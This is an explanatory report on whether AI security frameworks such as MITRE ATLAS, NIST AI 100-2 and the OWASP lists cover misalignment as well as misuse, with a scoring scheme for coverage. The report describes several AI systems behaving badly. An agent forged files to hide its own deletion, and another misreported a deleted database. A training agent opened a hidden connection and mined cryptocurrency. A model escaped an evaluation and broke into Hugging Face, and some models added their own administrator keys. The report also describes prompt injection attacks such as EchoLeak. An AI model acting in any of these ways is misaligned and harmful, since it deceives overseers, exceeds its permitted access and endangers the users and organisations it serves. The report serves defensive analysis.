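# Do AI security and risk frameworks cover misalignment, or only misuse?

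## What separates misuse from misalignment, and what counts as covering either?

AI security and risk frameworks set out risks, threats or measures to help organisations work out what could go wrong with an AI system and what to do about it. Governments, standards bodies, security groups and AI developers have all published them. Security frameworks usually start from an attacker who wants to steal, break or exploit something, but AI systems can also do harm without an attacker. Misuse occurs when a person directs a system to a harmful end. Misalignment occurs when a system acts on goals or in ways that its developers and users did not intend, without an attacker having caused it. Policymakers are starting to address misuse but are less aware of misalignment, according to *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, an article from the Center for Strategic and International Studies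 (CSIS), a Washington think tank.

### Who caused the harm, and did anyone intend it?

The main kinds of harm differ in who or what caused them and whether anyone intended them. Researchers have used both distinctions to sort AI risks before. *The AI risk repository* (2024), a large database of risks from earlier publications, categorizes the causes of risks by entity, intent and timing. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) lists intent and entity among seven dimensions of risk.

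| Kind of harm | Who or what causes it | Who intends it | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse | A person who directs the system | That person | A hacker uses a model to help attack critical infrastructure |
| Attack on an AI system | An outsider who interferes with the system | That outsider | Hidden instructions on a website turn an agent against its user |
| Mistake | The system, for want of information or ability | Nobody | An agent running a power grid does not know that a line needs maintenance, and overloads it |
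| Misalignment | The system, through what it learned in training | No developer or user | A coding system learns to get its code accepted instead of writing good code |

In this field, an agent is an AI system that uses tools to take actions towards a goal over many steps. The website example is a prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material that a model reads, and those instructions divert the model from its user's purpose. Poisoning training data is another attack on the system itself.

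The other three examples come from Google DeepMind. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) divided the risks of very capable AI into misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks. They separated these by which actor, if any, has bad intent, because defences against a hostile person differ from defences against a hostile system. The adversary is the user in misuse and the AI in misalignment, while mistakes have no adversary. Structural risks are harms that arise among many people, organisations and AI systems, and that no change to one person's behaviour or one system's controls would have prevented. Shah and colleagues set mistakes and structural risks aside, arguing that testing and other ordinary safety engineering already make severe accidents rare and that structural risks often need new norms or institutions.

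Misuse and misalignment call for different measures. Against misuse, Shah and colleagues would keep dangerous capabilities from bad actors by vetting users, watching for harmful requests, training the model to refuse them, and guarding its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) against theft. Against misalignment, they want better oversight during training and, in case that fails, would treat the model as an untrusted insider, with limited access and a monitor on its actions. Both sets of measures include monitoring and access control, applied to people in one case and to the model in the other. A framework can therefore recommend monitoring and access control and still lead its readers to watch only the users.

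Intent is hard to judge in a machine. Shah and colleagues define misalignment as harm that a system causes knowingly, against its developer's intent, but they use "knowingly" broadly. It covers any harm whose reason lies in the system or its training, so that the system could in principle predict it. On this definition, a lending model that rejects minority applicants because of a learned bias is misaligned, even though it has no plan. If a model jokes about death to a user who, unknown to the model, is at a funeral, the harm is a mistake because its reason lies outside the system. CSIS, by contrast, counts any departure from what people intended as misalignment, even a chatbot's suggestion to walk to the car wash, and then separates ordinary errors from strategic conduct such as concealment. The boundary between mistakes and misalignment is therefore unclear, but it is usually much easier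 to tell whether an attacker was involved.

The other well-known classification has no category called misalignment. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific review that more than 30 countries and international organisations helped to guide, sorts risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. Malicious use corresponds roughly to misuse. Systemic risks are broad effects on jobs and human autonomy. Malfunctions include reliability problems, such as false information and faulty reasoning, and loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is extremely costly or impossible. The report covers attacks on AI systems both in a box on prompt injection in the reliability chapter and in the chapter on cyberattacks, which falls under malicious use.

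In this scheme, misalignment is one cause of loss of control. Bengio and colleagues write that it is the more common concern, but that a person could also design or instruct a system to undermine human control. A framework with a "loss of control" heading therefore may not cover misalignment, because the heading may refer only to systems that people designed or instructed to do this. Bengio and colleagues also reserve the term for severe scenarios, which they distinguish from the unintended behaviour that current systems already show.

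Real cases can involve both misuse and misalignment. Shah and colleagues give the example of a misaligned system that recruits a criminal to help copy its weights out of the company. The two still need separate scores, because success against one does not carry over to the other. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) argue in *Misalignment or misuse?* that an aligned system still creates a substantial risk of catastrophic misuse, and that many current alignment techniques plausibly increase that risk. A system that reliably does what people ask is also useful to people who ask for terrible things.

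### Deceptive behaviour, power-seeking and goal misgeneralisation

Misalignment is too broad a term to look for in a document. Three narrower behaviours are easier to find, or to find missing.

A system behaves deceptively when it gives its overseers a false picture of its actions, abilities or aims. This definition depends on the system's outputs and their effects, not on whether it has experiences or beliefs. *Tmax* (2026), a paper on training agents to work at a computer's command line, describes an agent that was asked to extract figures from a set of financial documents. The agent deleted the documents by accident, created placeholder files under the same names, and wrote the table of invoices by hand. In its written reasoning, it acknowledged that it could not complete the task properly without the originals. The run scored zero, so the trick failed. The deletion was a mistake, but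 it led to deception when the agent covered it up. Nobody had attacked the agent or told it to cheat.

Power-seeking means that a system gains or keeps access, resources or freedom from correction beyond what its task needs. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) points out that a system need not "want" power in a human sense to do this, because spare resources and continued operation are useful for almost any goal. *Let It Flow* (2025) reports an example from the training of ROME, an agent model built on Alibaba's cloud. The cloud firewall flagged a burst of security violations from the training servers, and the team traced them to the agent, which was then in reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). The agent had opened a hidden connection to an outside address, of a kind that can bypass the controls on incoming traffic, and had diverted processors to mining cryptocurrency. The prompts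 had not asked for these actions, and the tasks did not require them. It is impossible to tell from the logs what purpose, if any, the mining served, but it still counts as power-seeking because the definition does not depend on purpose.

How common power-seeking is remains in dispute. Azarm, Wei and Nambiar (2026), in *SysAdmin*, had seven leading models administer a Linux computer across 2,800 tasks. They looked for actions such as a model adding its own public key to the administrator account while configuring remote access, which would let it log in again later. After correction against human judgements, the rate of power-seeking ranged from 0 to about 5 per cent per model. The method caught every case when the researchers explicitly prompted models to seek power, so the low rates are probably not due to missed cases. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) discusses a theoretical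 objection by the philosopher Dmitri Gallow, who argues that nobody can show that AI agents will seek power in a troubling way without substantial assumptions about what those agents are like. This objection concerns predictions about future systems. A framework needs to cover the behaviour even at a rate of a few per cent, because an agent in daily use may carry out thousands of tasks.

Goal misgeneralisation means that a system keeps its abilities in a new situation but pursues a different goal from the one its training was meant to teach. In the standard example, from *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), researchers trained an agent on a simple video game called CoinRun. The agent earned 10 points for reaching a coin and nothing for anything else, and in training the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin, the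 agent got past the obstacles as skilfully as before, but it missed the coin and went to the end of the level. The reward had been correct, but "get the coin" and "go to the end" had earned the same points in training, and the agent had learned the wrong goal. A DeepMind replication, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), found that modest variety in training fixed the problem in this game. An agent trained with coins scattered over the last fifth of the level later found them anywhere in the level.

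Language models can fail in the same way. *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (2026) describes models that learned to pursue the position instead of the answer after training on multiple-choice questions whose correct answer was always option A. As of April 2025, according to Shah and colleagues, nobody had seen goal misgeneralisation produce a long-term goal. They were more uncertain about that step than about any other on the path to a system that deliberately deceives its developers.

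### Four kinds of framework

A threat catalogue lists ways things can go wrong, often with countermeasures. MITRE ATLAS, for example, pairs attack techniques with mitigations. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues, 2024) describes ATLAS's scope as exclusively cybersecurity and AI security. A risk management standard, such as ISO/IEC 42001, sets out how an organisation should find and treat its own risks. A law or official code, such as the EU AI Act and the code of practice that supports it, places duties on developers. A company safety policy ties safeguards to what a developer's models can do. Under its policy, OpenAI treated three new models as "High" capability in cybersecurity and in biological and chemical risk, and added safeguards to match, according to its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026).

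These documents differ in purpose, so a catalogue that only describes threats should not be faulted for placing no duties on anyone. They can still all be compared by how much a reader who follows each one would have to do about a misaligned system.

### Remove the attacker, then score what remains

The test starts with whether each entry would still apply if nobody meant harm. An entry on poisoned training data would not, because poisoning requires an attacker, but an entry that tells operators to limit an agent's permissions would, because an agent can abuse excessive permissions without outside help. The wording sometimes shows whether an attacker is assumed. Chin prefers "risk modelling" to the security term "threat modelling" because a threat model implies a threat actor, and some AI risks have none.

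An entry that applies only when there is an attacker adds nothing to the coverage of misalignment, however effective it is against attacks. An entry that applies without an attacker may still address only ordinary mistakes. For example, a rule that staff must check a chatbot's facts has little to do with deception or power-seeking. Each remaining entry therefore gets a separate score from 0 to 4 for each of the three behaviours. The sample wordings below are illustrations for power-seeking.

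| Coverage level | Meaning | Sample wording |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Absent | "Keep unauthorised users away from the model." |
| 1 | Implied by general wording | "Monitor the system for anomalies." |
| 2 | Named | "Agents may acquire access or resources that their task does not need." |
| 3 | Given its own test or control | "Set the minimum access for each task and flag anything the agent acquires above it." |
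| 4 | Required with checkable evidence | "Developers must run this test before release and give the results and logs to an outside assessor." |

A framework's score for a behaviour is that of its strongest entry. Synonyms count, so an entry on "scheming" names deceptive behaviour. A heading such as "misalignment" or "loss of control" with no description scores 1, because it implies all three behaviours without naming any of them. "Required" means that adopters of the framework must do it, so a voluntary standard can reach level 4. Evidence is checkable when someone outside the team that built the system can examine it. A test of only one form of a behaviour still earns level 3. This last rule is generous. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) observes that researchers often measure power-seeking through a stand-in, such as a refusal to shut down. A model might pass that test and still accumulate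 access it doesn't need.

### A worked example: "monitor the system for anomalies"

Suppose a framework contains this control and nothing more specific. The control still applies without an attacker, since a system can behave oddly by itself. But it names none of the three behaviours, and an organisation could satisfy it with a firewall and a chart of network traffic, so the framework scores 1 for each behaviour.

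General monitoring deserves more than 0, as the ROME case shows. A general-purpose firewall raised the alarm, but the team first treated the alerts as a conventional security incident, perhaps a badly configured network or an intruder, because nothing in them pointed to the agent. The violations kept recurring, and the team found the cause only when it compared the times of the alerts with the agent's own logs.

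Cryptocurrency mining was also easier to detect because it looks like a break-in. The forged files in the *Tmax* case would probably have set off no firewall, because writing files in its own workspace is part of the agent's job. The CoinRun agent is even harder to detect, because after the coin moved it did exactly what it had done in training. A monitor that had learned normal play from training would have flagged nothing.

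To score 3, wording has to say what to look for. For power-seeking, the method of Azarm and colleagues converts almost directly into a control: define the minimum resources and permissions a task requires, and flag any agent that exceeds them. This kind of monitoring is practical. In *RSIGym* (2026), a separate agent monitored a research agent's actions and spending in real time, and caught a model using resources outside its budget. For deceptive behaviour, the control could read: "Compare the agent's account of its work with an independent log of its actions, and investigate any mismatch." For goal misgeneralisation, it could be a test before release: "Put the system in situations where the intended goal and a likely substitute lead to different actions, and record which one it follows." Each control scores 3 only for the behaviour it addresses.

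To reach level 4, the framework would have to make the test compulsory and let an outside assessor see the evidence. A pass rate alone would be weak evidence. A September 2026 update to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings. It says readers should weigh that absence alongside the remaining failures, the limits of monitoring and the signs that the model could tell it was being tested, so the assessor would need to see those findings too.

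## Do threat catalogues built around an attacker leave room for misalignment?

Security teams use threat catalogues to identify how a system could be harmed, and most of these catalogues assume an attacker. MITRE ATLAS describes techniques for attacking AI systems. NIST AI 100-2, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, classifies such attacks. The OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications ranks the main security risks of software built on large language models (LLMs). *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (2025) proposes a broader catalogue and argues that each of the existing ones covers "only slices" of the threats to AI. ATLAS and the NIST taxonomy leave misalignment out almost by design. The OWASP list comes closer, because one of its main entries applies even when there is no attacker.

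### How ATLAS describes an attack

ATLAS takes its form from ATT&CK, an older catalogue of attacks on ordinary computer systems. Both come from MITRE, an American non-profit that runs research centres for the government. MITRE (2026) describes ATT&CK as a knowledge base of adversary tactics and techniques "grounded in real-world observations". A tactic is what an attacker wants to achieve at one stage of an attack, and a technique is a way to achieve it. For example, the tactic might be getting into a company's network, and the technique might be emailing its staff a link to a fake login page. ATT&CK is a matrix with a column for each tactic and the techniques listed beneath it.

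ATLAS took 14 of its 16 tactics from ATT&CK, according to MITRE's release notes, *October 2021* (2021). The catalogue then had 30 techniques. By November 2025 it had 84, along with 32 mitigations and 42 case studies, but still 16 tactics, according to *MITRE ATLAS explained*, a guide by the security company Vectra AI.

MITRE also wants evidence for each technique. Its *Updates* (2025) explain that it grades techniques as feasible, demonstrated or realized, ranging from a research result to use in a real attack. Case studies match the steps of an attack to techniques.

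This design has no natural place for a system that goes wrong without an attacker, because every technique is listed under an attacker's aim. The CoinRun agent learned the wrong goal in training, which no adversary's tactic describes. The agent in the *Tmax* case also acted without an attacker when it forged a table of invoices to cover up its own accident.

Power-seeking is harder to place because it can look exactly like an attack. Intruders also open hidden connections and mine cryptocurrency, as the ROME agent did, and ATT&CK has techniques for both. An analyst could therefore find matching entries, but those entries describe an intruder, so the analyst would look for one, as ROME's developers did at first.

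*ATX-1*, a threat catalogue from a small independent project called AEGIS, starts from the premise that neither ATT&CK nor ATLAS covers an agent that becomes a threat without anyone having compromised it. AEGIS is promoting a rival catalogue, but the structure of the MITRE matrices supports this premise.

### What the 2026 releases added

A growing part of ATLAS covers agents. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) describes a project with 16 companies, whose latest phase ended with the April 2026 updates. The project helped develop more than 45 new techniques and sub-techniques, over 10 mitigations and over 20 case studies. Cunningham and Dotter say that agents create new risks for organisations because they can decide and act with less human oversight. But they also say that this creates "new opportunities for adversaries", and they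 define ATLAS as a catalogue of what adversaries do to AI systems.

The additions that MITRE and its partners describe fit that definition. MITRE's entries from autumn 2025 include taking credentials from an agent's configuration and using an agent's tools to send data out. MITRE also renamed one technique from "LLM Plugin Compromise" to "AI Agent Tool Invocation". The new name would suit an agent that misused a tool unprompted, but the technique still belongs to a matrix of attackers' aims. A case study from early 2026, SesameOp, concerns a backdoor whose operators sent it commands through OpenAI's Assistants API, a service that lets other programs use OpenAI's models. The service itself had not gone wrong. The attackers used it as a tool, which, according to Zenity, a security company that contributed the case, let them hide among legitimate AI traffic.

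MITRE's investigation of OpenClaw comes closest to misalignment. OpenClaw is an open-source agent that can complete tasks without continuous human oversight, so it could fail without an attacker. Sundar (2026) explains in *MITRE ATLAS OpenClaw Investigation Discovers New and Likeliest Techniques* that MITRE matched the incidents to ATLAS entries, charted the flow of the attack and looked for "chokepoint techniques that adversaries rely on". This method shows a defender where to interrupt an attack, but it does little to explain why an agent went wrong when nobody was attacking it.

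According to MITRE's *Updates* (2026), ATT&CK's October 2026 release also adds AI-focused and AI-enabled techniques and an entry on an AI-assisted breach of Mexican government infrastructure. MITRE presents all these additions as coverage of recent adversary activity.

MITRE now updates ATLAS every month, so it could add an entry for misaligned agents at any time. As of May 2026, it had not announced one.

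### Goals, knowledge and access in NIST AI 100-2

NIST AI 100-2 is a taxonomy of adversarial machine learning, the study of attacks on systems that learn from data. Its 2025 edition sorts attacks by the attacker's goals, knowledge and access, whereas ATLAS follows an attack through its stages. The NIST distinctions matter for defence. For example, a developer can screen training data to stop someone who can slip false examples into it, and filter questions to stop someone who can only type them into the finished system.

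Without an attacker, there are no attacker's goals, knowledge or access to classify. The attack most similar to goal misgeneralisation is the backdoor, in which an attacker poisons the training so that a model behaves normally until some trigger appears. A model with a backdoor and a model that has learned the wrong goal can look alike, since both do well in familiar situations and badly in a particular new one. But an investigator working from a taxonomy of attacks will ask who tampered with the data, and in the CoinRun case nobody had.

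### Excessive agency with no attacker

The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP) is a non-profit foundation that publishes ranked lists of security risks for developers. The third version of its LLM list came out on 4 August 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*. Prompt injection stayed in first place, and excessive agency rose from sixth to third.

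An application has excessive agency when its developer has given the model more power to act than it needs. OWASP's *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency* defines it as the vulnerability that allows damaging actions in response to a model's unexpected, ambiguous or manipulated outputs, "regardless of what is causing the LLM to malfunction". The causes of malfunction it lists include prompt injection, but also a harmless prompt that is badly written and a model that performs poorly, so the entry applies even when there is no attacker. According to Infosecurity Magazine, the 2026 edition keeps much the same definition and the same three root causes of excessive agency: too many functions, too many permissions and too much autonomy.

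OWASP's main example is an assistant that summarises a user's incoming email. The developer has chosen a mail tool that can also send messages, and a malicious email tricks the model into forwarding sensitive information to an attacker. Any of three changes would stop this: a tool without the sending function, read-only access to the mailbox, or a rule that the user must approve each message. All three would work equally well if the assistant forwarded the information for no reason anyone could find. Read-only access would also have helped in the *Tmax* case, because the agent could not have deleted the financial documents and so would have had no accident to cover up.

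These controls do not work for every agent. OWASP advises developers to avoid open-ended tools, such as one that runs any command on the computer, but an agent whose job is to work at the command line needs exactly that tool. Administering a computer also requires administrator rights, so in the Linux experiments by Azarm and colleagues, a model that added its own key to the administrator account gained a way back in without exceeding its permissions. Excessive agency concerns the access that a developer gives an agent, while power-seeking also includes access that the agent gains for itself.

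Larry Maccherone, the founder of Lumenize, doubts that limits on agents deserve such a high rank. He argues that an agent with less freedom is also less able to find and repair its own security flaws, according to ReversingLabs, a software security company. He would prefer better feedback, so that people and systems notice failures quickly and trace their causes. Better feedback would also help against misalignment, but leaving repairs to the agent is riskier because it only works if the agent is pursuing the right goal.

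Two other OWASP entries can apply without an attacker. Misinformation covers incorrect, unsupported or misleading output that looks credible enough to influence a person or another system. The forged invoices would qualify, although the causes Infosecurity Magazine mentions, such as hallucination and biased data, lead to mistakes rather than forgery. Unbounded consumption covers runaway use of computing power. Eilon Cohen of Pillar Security points out in the ReversingLabs article that an agent caught in a loop can exhaust a budget just as an attacker can. The quotas OWASP recommends would also restrict an agent that took computing power for its own use.

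The new ranking provides some evidence on what security practitioners overlook. OWASP collected 7,714 incident records from public vulnerability databases and a database of AI harms, and 6,639 of them had enough detail to classify. The incidents counted for a quarter of the ranking and a vote by practitioners for three-quarters. Misinformation ranked near the bottom in the vote but near the top in the incident data, the widest gap on the list according to *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), an analysis by the security vendor Invicti. It finished seventh overall.

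Mend.io, another vendor, concludes from this gap in *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* that practitioners think mainly about attackers, while the most expensive failures involve no attacker. But the published comparison covers how often incidents occur, not what they cost. It does suggest that practitioners underrate failures in which a model is wrong, though most of those are probably mistakes rather than misalignment. Incident counts can also understate the risk from attackers. Prompt injection would have dropped out of the top ten on incidents alone, which OWASP attributes to teams working hard to prevent it.

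The list's central advice is to build the surrounding system so that nothing important breaks when the model "is fooled", and usually a person does the fooling. Steve Wilson, who founded the list, says more broadly in the announcement from OWASP (2026) that security should assume AI will "sometimes fail or be fooled". But the list covers only models that serve as components of an application, as Invicti explains. Once a model becomes an actor with tools and memory, OWASP refers readers to its separate list for agents.

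### Trend Micro on "rogue AI"

A vendor had described the gap two years earlier. Trend Micro's *Rogue AI* (2024), an article from a company that sells security products, compares OWASP's work, ATLAS and the AI risk repository from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Trend Micro uses "rogue AI" for systems that act against the interests of their creators, their users or humanity, and it distinguishes three types:

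| Type of rogue AI | How it arises | Closest term |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious | An attacker installs an AI system on someone else's computers to do the attacker's work | Misuse |
| Subverted | An attacker turns an existing AI system to a new purpose, for example by prompt injection | Attack on an AI system |
| Accidental | People make errors, or the technology has limits | Mistake or misalignment |

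Only the accidental type has no attacker. Trend Micro's examples are hallucinations, excessive privileges and careless handling of sensitive data, which are closer to mistakes than to misalignment. A system that has learned the wrong goal would have to go in the same category as a misconfigured one.

Trend Micro found that ATLAS covered subverted rogue AI but not malicious rogue AI, and did not address rogue AI directly. It linked almost every entry on the OWASP list to rogue AI, but found no entry for misalignment itself and no distinction between deliberate and accidental harm. It preferred the MIT repository, which sorts risks by cause. Trend Micro wanted security teams to combine information about causes with attack details, and to check systems for alignment before and after release.

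The Trend Micro article was right that something was missing, but its definition of misalignment makes the gap unclear. It applies the word to an AI that "has been compromised or is behaving in an unintended manner", which covers both a model hijacked by an attacker and a model with the wrong goal. A security team that adopted this definition could reasonably keep looking only for attackers.

Tom Kranz, who writes and speaks about security, argues in *What Trend Micro gets wrong about Rogue AI* that rogue AI does not exist and that there are only tools that people can use for attack or defence. In his view, AI products are software, much of it badly written, and organisations already know how to assess threats and manage risks but do it poorly. He adds that Trend Micro has a commercial interest in raising alarm because it sells AI-based security tools, and that OWASP, MITRE and MIT represent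 only a tiny part of the security community.

The point about commercial interest is fair and applies to most of the companies that comment on these catalogues. Kranz is also right about the value of the basics. The remedies for excessive agency are ordinary security practice, and Mend.io notes that application security has had them for twenty years. But a tool for attack or defence has a person directing it, and nobody directed the ROME agent to mine cryptocurrency. Ordinary risk management can handle such a case only if the people doing it have listed "the agent does this by itself" as a risk.

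### The case for keeping catalogues adversarial

ATLAS does not necessarily need an entry for misalignment, because much of its value comes from being narrow. Defenders can look for the traces that a demonstrated attack technique leaves, and they can carry it out themselves to test their alarms. Cunningham and Dotter describe scripts for this purpose, starting with prompt injection against company chatbots. Thoughtworks' *MITRE ATLAS* (2026), a technology consultancy's assessment, recommends the catalogue as a shared vocabulary grounded in research on real incidents. Thoughtworks finds that teams without such a vocabulary often overlook security risks or reduce them to a box-ticking exercise. An entry such as "the model may pursue the wrong goal" would have no typical trace and no standard test, and many such entries would make the catalogue less useful to the people who rely on it now.

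Entries that describe actions also keep some of their value when a model performs the actions. In July 2026, an OpenAI model broke out of an evaluation and hacked into the AI company Hugging Face. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* concludes that the model's speed and autonomy were new but its methods were not. A defender watching for stolen credentials had a chance of noticing them whether a person or a model had stolen them. However, the format still has a place for an attacker, and people fill it in. In its analysis of the incident, the security company Deepwatch listed the evaluation agent as the "Intrusion Set", a label analysts normally use for a hacking group's activity.

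The argument that only attacks can be observed and tested is weaker than it used to be. Azarm and colleagues measured power-seeking by looking for definite actions, without involving an attacker. Some forms of power-seeking and deceptive behaviour could probably meet MITRE's standard of evidence today. Goal misgeneralisation would be harder to catalogue because it appears only when the situation changes, and because the unintended goal varies between systems.

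A better reason to leave ATLAS unchanged is that it exists to help defenders against adversaries. A separate catalogue could just as carefully document agents that go wrong without an attacker. This division is safe as long as nobody mistakes a complete ATLAS review for a complete review of an agent's risks.

### Coverage levels

| Catalogue | Deceptive behaviour | Power-seeking | Goal misgeneralisation |
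|---|---|---|---|
| MITRE ATLAS (additions announced to May 2026) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| NIST AI 100-2 (2025 edition) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026 edition) | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The zeros arise because MITRE and NIST organise their entries around an attacker. Some ATLAS mitigations might also restrain an agent that went wrong by itself, since tighter access limits work on any agent. A more generous scorer could therefore give ATLAS a 1 for power-seeking. But MITRE presents its mitigations as responses to attacks, so a reader who is not worried about an attack has little reason to look them up.

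The OWASP list scores 1 throughout because its definition of excessive agency covers malfunctions of every kind but names none of the three behaviours. It comes closest to a higher score on power-seeking, where OWASP tells developers to minimise permissions and to log an agent's activity so that they can spot undesirable actions. That is most of what level 3 requires. The list would score 3 if OWASP also told developers to flag any access that an agent had gained for itself.

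## What do security lists for AI agents say about agents that go wrong by themselves?

OWASP's Top 10 for Agentic Applications (2025) goes further than its LLM list, as its tenth entry, Rogue Agents, covers misalignment as well as attacks. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, by the Australian Signals Directorate and five other agencies (2026), goes further still, with guidance on how to catch an agent that misreports its own work. Cisco's catalogue is intended to cover safety as well as security, but most of its entries describe an attacker's aims. All three give weak coverage of agents that have learned the wrong goal.

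### Goal hijack and rogue agents

Most of the ten OWASP entries describe something an attacker does, such as poisoning an agent's memory or forging messages between agents. Four can apply without an attacker. Tool misuse covers an agent that stays within its permissions but uses a legitimate tool unsafely, such as by deleting valuable data. Cascading failures start from a single fault, such as a hallucination, and spread between agents. Human-agent trust exploitation can come from "adversaries or misaligned designs", according to the definition quoted by Resilient Cyber, a newsletter whose author sat on the list's review board. The fourth entry is rogue agents (ASI10).

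ASI10 is easiest to understand beside ASI01, Agent Goal Hijack, in which an attacker changes what an agent is trying to do. *Agentic Security* (Sotiropoulos, 2026) illustrates ASI01 with a variant of EchoLeak, an attack on Microsoft's Copilot assistant. The attacker emails a company and hides in the message an instruction to reply with the full conversation and earlier attachments. When an employee later asks Copilot to summarise the email thread, Copilot treats the hidden text as part of its task and sends the material outside the company. The employee has done nothing wrong, and the new goal comes entirely from the attacker.

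Sotiropoulos, who chaired the work on the list, illustrates ASI10 with an incident on the coding platform Replit. An agent hallucinated a maintenance task and ran a command that deleted a live database. It then gave misleading answers instead of reporting the deletion, and carried on as if nothing were wrong. No hidden instruction was involved. As in the *Tmax* case, the deceptive behaviour followed a mistake.

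### Does "rogue" mean compromised or misaligned?

Summaries of ASI10 differ on what it covers. Indusface, a security company, describes it as misalignment that develops without any attacker. Snyk's *Rogue agents*, a training course, defines rogue agents as "malicious or compromised". Microsoft's *Addressing the OWASP Top 10 Risks in Agentic AI* includes both agents that drift and agents that someone has compromised.

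The people who led OWASP's work on the list explicitly include misalignment. In their announcement, *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario wrote that some agents had begun to show "misalignment, concealment, and self-directed action". In later slides, Sotiropoulos describes an agent that "becomes misaligned or compromised". The confusion comes from OWASP's definition, which, as Resilient Cyber quotes it, begins with "malicious or compromised AI agents" that depart from their intended function or authorised scope. Taken alone, this wording suggests agents that someone has hijacked or built to do harm.

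The examples also support the broader reading. PointGuard AI's *OWASP ASI10* lists agents that appear compliant while pursuing hidden objectives, take over trusted workflows, collude, copy themselves, or engage in reward hacking, which means gaming the measure of their success. PointGuard AI says ASI10 concerns how an agent behaves once it has begun to diverge, whatever the cause. A prompt injection may be the trigger, but the injection itself belongs under ASI01.

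ASI10 therefore covers both compromised and misaligned agents, even when there is no attacker, but it fits misalignment imperfectly. Sotiropoulos gives three causes of rogue behaviour: repeated injections, compromised components and behavioural drift. Only drift can happen without an attacker, and it implies that the agent once had the right goal. The CoinRun agent never had the right goal, and running to the end of a level was not malicious.

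Defining rogue agents by their behaviour is practical because operators rarely know the cause of a problem when they first notice it, as the ROME case showed. An entry that covers every cause lets a team contain the agent first and investigate afterwards. But the cause matters when the team repairs the system. Restoring a clean copy should fix an agent that an attacker altered, but a misaligned agent may well do the same thing again, because the clean copy has had the same training. A team that relies on the phrase "malicious or compromised" might never consider that possibility.

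OWASP's *Agentic AI Threats and Mitigations*, a longer taxonomy from February 2025, already had an entry called "misaligned and deceptive behaviours". The taxonomy contains 17 types of threat, according to the security vendor Fidelis Security, which describes the Top 10 as the "fast-access version". OWASP updated the taxonomy to match the Top 10 when it released that list. The entry's title is clearer about misalignment than the definition of ASI10, so a team that reads only the Top 10 is more likely to think of hijacked agents.

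Sotiropoulos is careful to put the word "deceptive" in quotation marks. In his slides, he attributes such behaviour to over-optimisation and tells the audience that it is "not a Terminator Movie". He also cites OpenAI's finding that an emphasis on supplying answers makes hallucinations worse. This explanation makes the behaviour less mysterious, but operators still need a way to detect false reports.

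### What OWASP tells developers to do

Many of the measures limit what a rogue agent can damage. Sotiropoulos recommends strict limits on tools, closed environments for running code, and human approval for individual actions. Resilient Cyber also recommends using "trust zones" to separate agents from one another and being able to contain a rogue agent quickly.

Other measures could detect an agent that goes wrong by itself. Sotiropoulos tells developers to watch for drift, unexpected tool use and new communication partners, and to treat anomalies as they would an insider threat. Shah and colleagues similarly proposed treating a model as an untrusted insider. Watching for new communication partners could have caught the ROME agent's hidden connection. Combined with strict limits on tools, this monitoring helps developers notice when an agent exceeds those limits.

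The advice on deceptive behaviour is less specific. Sotiropoulos recommends logging everything and running regular red-team exercises, in which testers try to provoke failures, including rogue behaviour. To check an agent's honesty, someone also has to compare the logs with what the agent reported, and neither he nor Resilient Cyber describes that step.

Another difficulty, Snyk points out, is that a rogue agent's actions can each look reasonable, with the harm visible only in the pattern. This is a problem for any control that approves actions one at a time. In the experiments by Azarm and colleagues, for example, a reviewer might well have assumed that the extra administrator key was part of the job.

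### How the misaligned half of ASI10 can disappear

In its account of how its products address the OWASP list, Microsoft includes drifting agents in its broad opening summary but does not mention drift when it describes its controls for ASI10. It recognises in the summary that a system can be "working as designed" while taking steps that a person would be unlikely to approve. It then links two controls to ASI10. Agents built in Copilot Studio, its tool for making agents, cannot change their own logic unless someone republishes them, and its Agent 365 product detects "compromised agents".

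The first control would still restrain a misaligned agent. In Microsoft's example, a hidden instruction leads a support agent to try to add a new action that forwards logs to an outside address. The agent cannot add the action by itself, even if it came up with the idea unprompted. The control therefore helps against one kind of power-seeking, but it does nothing about a goal that the model learned in training, because that goal is already present when someone publishes the agent.

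According to Sotiropoulos and colleagues, Microsoft also has a separate taxonomy of the ways agents fail, which refers to OWASP's longer threat document. The product guidance should not be treated as a substitute for that taxonomy. The guidance matters here because companies often learn about a security list from a vendor's explanation of which product handles which entry. A customer who follows Microsoft's explanation could reasonably conclude that detecting compromised agents is enough to address ASI10.

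### The six agencies' guidance

The May 2026 guidance comes from the Australian Signals Directorate, the cyber security agencies of Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, and two US agencies. The agencies cover the behaviour of agents as well as threats and vulnerabilities, and advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks.

Their account of behaviour begins with "goal misalignment". An agent may find a shortcut that technically achieves its goal but defeats the purpose, which the agencies call specification gaming. In their example, an agent told to maximise a system's uptime disables security updates because they require a restart. This differs from goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent learns the wrong goal even though its designers rewarded the right thing, as happened in CoinRun. The uptime agent pursues the goal that people gave it, but they expressed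 that goal badly.

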